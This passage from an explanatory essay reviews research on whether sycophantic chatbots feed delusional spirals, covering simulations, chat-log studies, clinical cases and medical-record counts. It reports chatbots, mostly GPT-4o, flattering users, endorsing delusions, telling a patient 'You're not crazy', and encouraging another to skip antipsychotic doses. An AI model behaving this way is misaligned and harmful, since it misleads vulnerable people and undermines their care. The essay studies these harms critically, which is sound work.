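The other remedy is to warn people. The researchers told the user exactly how the sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not the value of π, which she had to estimate from the conversation. This cut the spiral rate a lot, though the rate stayed significantly above the baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate declined from 0.6 upwards, because the user notices when a chatbot agrees nearly all the time and then stops trusting it. The same thing may have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI noticed within days that its GPT-4o update was fawning. Milder flattery is more dangerous to a wary user, because she still learns something from the chatbot and so has reason to keep listening.

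Chandra and colleagues compare this to a known result in economics, Bayesian persuasion, in which a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. With both remedies combined, spirals were rare but still more common than the baseline when π was 0.2 or higher. The truthful sycophant did more harm to warned users than the one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

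Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement of 50 to 70% across leading models as a rough guide to how sycophantic real chatbots are on this scale. The best models Aquilina and colleagues tested confirmed delusions less often than even the lowest sycophantic setting in the simulations would imply. The two measures aren't equivalent, since a chatbot may refuse to endorse a delusion and still flatter the same person about everything else.

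### What the model leaves out

Chandra and colleagues say that their ideal reasoner sets an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. I doubt this holds for the unwarned user, because she wrongly assumes that every reply, even the hundredth, is fresh, impartial evidence. A less mathematical person who thought "it always says that" would do better.

The simulated user also has nobody else to talk to. Suppose she has become nearly certain of the falsehood, and a fully sycophantic chatbot that can invent evidence confirms it every round. A friend who passes on honest evidence of the same strength will support the truth three times in five and the falsehood twice in five, for an average gain of a fifth of a step toward the truth per report. It would take five such reports, on average, to cancel one flattering reply. Isolation therefore contributes to the loop, but occasional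 honest reports would be far too few to offset the chatbot's replies.

The model's most important limit is that it explains a delusional spiral but not a clinical delusion, which resists contrary evidence. The user ends up more than 99% confident in something false, but evidence can still change her mind, though slowly. She would return to 50% after receiving twelve more reports against the belief than for it, which would take about 60 reports on average from an honest source.

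The two failures could still occur in sequence. Agreement might first raise a person's confidence in a belief that can change, and whatever hardens delusions in psychosis might then make that belief fixed. This sequence would explain Sakata's account, but neither the model nor the clinical theories show that it happens.

Some reported cases look more like a corrupted check than a general breakdown in prediction. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reports that the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues at King's College London examined 17 cases from media reports and found delusions, but no hallucinations or disordered thoughts. Morrin called the effect "a sort of echo chamber for one". But news stories are an unreliable record of symptoms, because a reporter could easily miss a hallucination that a psychiatrist would ask about.

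### Causes besides agreement

Clinicians writing in 2026 have mostly kept sycophancy in their explanations and added other mechanisms. Keshavan, Torous and Yassin (2026) proposed four mechanisms in *Do generative AI chatbots increase psychosis risk?*, a commentary in World Psychiatry. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026) list them in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* as social substitution, confirmatory bias, hallucinated information, and external agency or aberrant salience. Only confirmatory bias is close to Sakata's loop. Abesadze and colleagues also propose their own "delusional feedback loop" of vulnerability, exposure, validation and repetition, which is nearly identical to Sakata's.

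Two of the other mechanisms have counterparts in the simulations. Hallucinated information from the chatbot that invented things at random caused some spirals without any flattery. Social substitution, in which the chatbot takes the place of other people, would remove the friend who gives honest reports.

Another group of psychiatrists, from King's College London and Germany's Protestant University of Applied Sciences, has proposed an "amplification spiral". Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in Futurism's *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* that the spiral combines chatbots' sycophancy with their mirroring of the user's way of speaking and their highly personalized content. Mirroring builds trust between people and may also build a user's trust in a chatbot. The researchers regard all three features as measurable, so someone could test the idea by varying one at a time.

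*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (2026) adds that in long conversations users may lose track of which thoughts were theirs and which came from the chatbot. This would help explain how a person could mistake a better-worded version of their own idea for a second opinion.

The simulations leave out one mechanism, external agency, which Taylor describes as attributing sentience or special agency to the AI. It could greatly increase the weight a person gives each reply. If the user in the model believed the chatbot's reports were right nine times in ten, when they are really right three times in five, each confirmation would multiply her odds by 9. She would then pass 99% after three net confirmations instead of twelve. Even a perfectly impartial chatbot would bring her to that point by chance in about 30% of long conversations. Its later reports would tend to pull her back,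 unless she had already acted on the belief.

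## Whether the loop appears in conversations and patients

Chandra and colleagues showed mathematically that a chatbot's agreement could lead a person into a false belief. Testing whether this happens to patients is harder, because researchers can't ethically make people psychotic. Most of the evidence comes from simulated users, donated chat logs and medical records.

### Simulated conversations

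In *Technological folie à deux* (2025), Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play both sides of 300 conversations. One copy played a user whose team had gone to lunch without them, with the user's level of paranoia varying between conversations. Another played a chatbot with one of six personas, which ranged from reinforcing the paranoia to asking curious questions. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

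Over ten turns, paranoia on each side predicted paranoia in the other side's next message. After allowing for how paranoid each side had already been, the user's effect on the chatbot (a coefficient of 0.45) was slightly stronger than the chatbot's effect on the user (0.37).

This looks like Sakata's loop, but the researchers had partly built it in by telling some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. The simulated user was also a language model and may have accepted suggestions as readily as the chatbot did. The researchers accept that their simulations provide little evidence about human thinking. Two of them, who work in British mental health clinics, write that they have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

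Several of the same institutions later ran a larger test, again with simulated users, that covered nine chatbots and 810 conversations. Becker's Behavioral Health describes it in *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an online experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule while talking to an AI agent. The default behavior of a popular chatbot made them more confident but brought them no closer to the right answer, much as if they had seen only confirming evidence. This is good evidence that agreement affects what people believe, but the belief was about a puzzle, and participants had little reason to hold on to it afterwards.

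### Chat logs from 19 people

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on real spirals, drawn from 390,447 messages between 19 people and their chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes the conversations. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was usually GPT-4o. Nine users developed pseudoscientific theories on subjects such as faster-than-light travel. One tried to found a church, and another died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

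The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages. More than 70% showed some form of sycophancy, but this measure is broad and includes summarizing what the user just said, which a good therapist also does.

An AI model labeled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. Mehta and colleagues then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of another one later in the conversation. For each speaker, their model has the form:

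log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + β₁ × z₁ + β₂ × z₂

Here z₁ is a running total of the other speaker's delusional messages, and z₂ is the same for the speaker's own. Each total fades by a fixed proportion every turn, and the β values convert the totals into effects on the odds. The user and the chatbot can each influence themselves and the other, which makes four paths of influence. The half-life is the number of turns by the influenced speaker it takes for an effect to fall by half.

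| Path of influence | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Effect on odds in next message | Effect on odds in third message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | × 1.1 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | × 1.1 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | × 1.7 |
| User to themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | × 1.5 |

The last two columns follow from the published estimates for an average participant. They are easier to interpret than β, which exaggerates the user's effect on the chatbot. Without fading, a β of 5.68 would multiply the odds almost 300 times, but this effect fades very fast, and the model applies a full turn of fading before the chatbot's next reply.

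If neither side has said anything delusional for a while, the estimates imply that the chatbot's next message has about a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion. That chance rises to 21% if the user has just endorsed one. A delusional message from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message is delusional from about 5% to 8%. Both effects have nearly disappeared by the third message.

Chatbots' earlier messages influenced their later ones for longer than users' messages did, and these effects accumulated because chatbots often endorsed delusions. In about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, their own earlier messages had raised the odds of a delusion at least sevenfold. Users' earlier messages had an effect that large in only 3%. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users cause sharp, brief rises in delusional content and that chatbots sustain it.

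### What becomes of the mirror

In the logs, the chatbots readily took up users' delusions, which supports Sakata's "hallucinatory mirror." But they continued with a delusion largely because they had already endorsed it, so they were not only reflecting the user. They also endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, while users did so in 15.3% of theirs. Some of that gap may reflect length, since a longer message has more room for a delusional claim.

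This persistence resembles Aquilina and colleagues' "narrative debt" and may likewise come from next-word prediction. If so, a chatbot that has stopped flattering the user could still keep a delusion going by staying consistent with its earlier replies.

A new conversation should therefore help, but the study can't show that it does, because its model assumes that all influence resets to zero at the start of each conversation. Some users worked hard to prevent a fresh start. One had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted the message into one conversation after another.

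Sakata's loop also requires the chatbot to affect the user. To test this, Mehta and colleagues compared their two-way model with a one-way version in which the chatbot echoes the user without influencing them. The two-way model fitted the logs better, and the difference was far larger than chance would explain (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988, p < 0.001). With this many messages, however, even a modest effect produces a very large statistic. Log-likelihood, the underlying measure of fit, improved by only about 1%.

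The better fit shows that the chatbot's messages help predict what the user will say next, but not that they change it. A chatbot reads the user's whole message, while the statistical model has only a yes-or-no label for it. If a user hints at a delusion and the label misses the hint, the chatbot may respond to it before the user states the belief. The chatbot's reply would then predict the user's next message without having influenced it.

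The labels make this a serious possibility. When the labeling model marked a user's message as delusional, a majority of human raters agreed only about two-thirds of the time, and the raters often disagreed among themselves. The model's input also included the three preceding messages, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the model more likely to mark the user's next message as delusional, which would look like the chatbot influencing the user.

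The participants were far from typical users. Many came from the Human Line Project, which supports people harmed by chatbots and has documented almost 300 cases, and journalists referred others. Moore and colleagues excluded logs with no sign of delusions. The study therefore shows what happens within a delusional spiral, but not how often conversations turn into one. Its labels describe what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed, and are not diagnoses.

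### The case of Ms. A

Pierre and colleagues had both a chat log and a clinical history for their patient at UCSF, whom they call Ms. A. She was 26, worked in medicine and understood how language models function. She had never been psychotic before, but she had a history of depression and anxiety and took a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. Sakata was not an author of the paper, and it does not connect Ms. A. with his 12 patients.

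After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wanted to know whether he had left behind an AI version of himself. Over another sleepless night, she pressed the chatbot to "unlock" information about him and told it to use "magical realism energy".

ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with him.

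Unlike the published accounts of Sakata's patients, the log shows who introduced the idea. Ms. A raised it, the chatbot resisted, and after she persisted, it began to encourage her and add new details. This is close to the order Sakata describes. However, she had asked for something like fiction, so some of the replies may reflect her instructions rather than a general tendency to agree.

Her delusions resolved with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, which now ran on GPT-5, and found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, she slept badly because of air travel and again came to believe she was in contact with her brother. She also thought ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three days in hospital and recovered on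 the same antipsychotic.

Pierre and colleagues say the second episode arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. This suggests that lost sleep and stimulants could make her psychotic without an agreeable chatbot. The chatbot may still have harmed her the first time, when it helped her build the belief that later returned. She had also stopped her medication before the relapse, so the two episodes differed in more than how the chatbot behaved.

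A chatbot can also worsen psychosis by undermining treatment. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who was already psychotic when he began spending his evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. It validated his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. He became less convinced of his delusions over about three months as he used the chatbot less. His doctors had also switched him to injections, which he could not skip at home, so either change could explain the improvement. The chatbot in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* also contradicted medical advice.

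### Medical records

Case reports can't show how common the problem is. Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They classified 28 patients, or 0.013%, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The chatbot amplified existing symptoms in 64% of these cases, was the subject of the delusions in 21%, and rarely triggered new symptoms.

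Of the 28 patients, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis. At least seven of these first-episode patients must have had symptoms before the chatbot made them worse, since most of the 28 already had symptoms for it to amplify. This fits the idea that chatbots have the most effect while a delusion is still forming. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, said such patients are "hungry for answers" about what they are starting to experience.

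Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it, and only 29% of them were in a first episode. Age may partly explain the difference between the groups, because first episodes usually occur in young adults, who are also more likely to use chatbots.

Twenty-four of the 28 chatbot cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That period covers about 23 of the study's 40 months, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases there. The researchers link the timing to GPT-4o's documented sycophancy. However, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* notes that ChatGPT launched only in 2022. The rapid growth in chatbot use since then could explain the increase even if every model had been equally agreeable.

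Doctors may also have become more likely to ask about chatbots and record the answers. Aarhus University's *New research* gives this as a probable reason for part of a similar rise in Danish records. The update that made GPT-4o especially sycophantic came nearly a year after the model's release and lasted less than a week. Comparing how often psychosis worsens among similarly heavy users of different models would test the effect of sycophancy better than counting cases before and after a release.

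The Danish study covered nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them. According to the science news site PsyPost, the harm was worsened delusions in 11 of them, or about 0.02% of all the patients. The Danish and Vanderbilt rates are similar, at one or two patients in 10,000.

Sakata's count of 12 patients in a few months seems high compared with those figures. Much of the difference comes from which patients each count includes. Sakata treated hospitalized patients, while Vanderbilt's total includes everyone who received mental health care there, most of whom presumably had no psychosis. Vanderbilt's count also starts in December 2022, when hardly anyone had used ChatGPT, while Sakata saw his patients in 2025.

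Records also miss cases, so the Vanderbilt rate is probably too low. Bergson's team worked from 187 entries that mentioned AI use, covering 73 patients, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026). Far more than 73 of 215,712 patients must have used a chatbot by 2026. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, points out that even patients who mention a chatbot may not disclose what they told it. Sakata, by contrast, had noticed a pattern and drew on accounts from patients and their families.

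Sakata's experience was probably unusual as well. A psychiatrist who sees a cluster of striking cases is more likely to write about them than one who sees none. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but "the wave never came", according to Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). Even at UCSF, Pierre had seen only a handful of cases.

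### Whether chatbot use is only a symptom

None of these counts shows whether the chatbots made anyone ill. Sarma suggested that heavy chatbot use is a symptom, but he also raised two other possibilities in an interview with López González for *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Chatbot use could bring on psychosis in a person with no predisposition, or it could make a predisposed person ill sooner or more severely. He told UCSF Magazine that a chatbot was unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone without any vulnerability, though nobody knows for sure.

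Sakata's moderate claim is nearly the same as Sarma's idea that chatbots worsen or hasten illness in predisposed people. The main challenge to Sakata's claim is that heavy chatbot use may be only a symptom, in which case the chatbot's replies would make no difference to the illness.

The Vanderbilt figures do little to settle this. People in a first episode might turn to a chatbot because they are confused and frightened, and their symptoms might then worsen at the same rate as they would have anyway. A researcher who classifies the chatbot as an amplifier is judging from a doctor's notes, which cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Ms. A's case is ambiguous too. She was already short of sleep when she first opened ChatGPT, so her long night of messages could have been an early sign of mania.

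Mehta and colleagues' logs are better evidence against the symptom explanation because they record what the chatbot said rather than how much the person used it. If the replies made no difference, they should not help predict the user's next message once the user's own history is known. The replies do help, but flawed labels could produce some or all of that result.

The puzzle experiment avoids the problem, since illness was not the reason participants used the chatbot. It shows that an agreeable chatbot can make people overconfident, which makes Sakata's explanation more plausible for patients. Evidence from an experiment with people at risk of psychosis is still missing. Researchers could ethically give some of these people a chatbot designed not to validate delusions and see whether they did better than those who kept their usual one.

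UCSF and Stanford University have begun a study that should at least clarify the order of events. López González reported in January 2026 that it would start later in the year, and by the fall the researchers were inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatry clinics to send in their chat logs. They have not yet reported results. They plan to compare the logs with what they know about each patient's mental health, and to include patients with depression and mania. Unlike the 19 donated logs, these should come with diagnoses and not be drawn from a support group for people harmed by chatbots. With accurate dates, the researchers may be able to tell whether a patient's delusions appeared before the chatbot began to endorse them, and whether heavy use came before or after other signs of illness.
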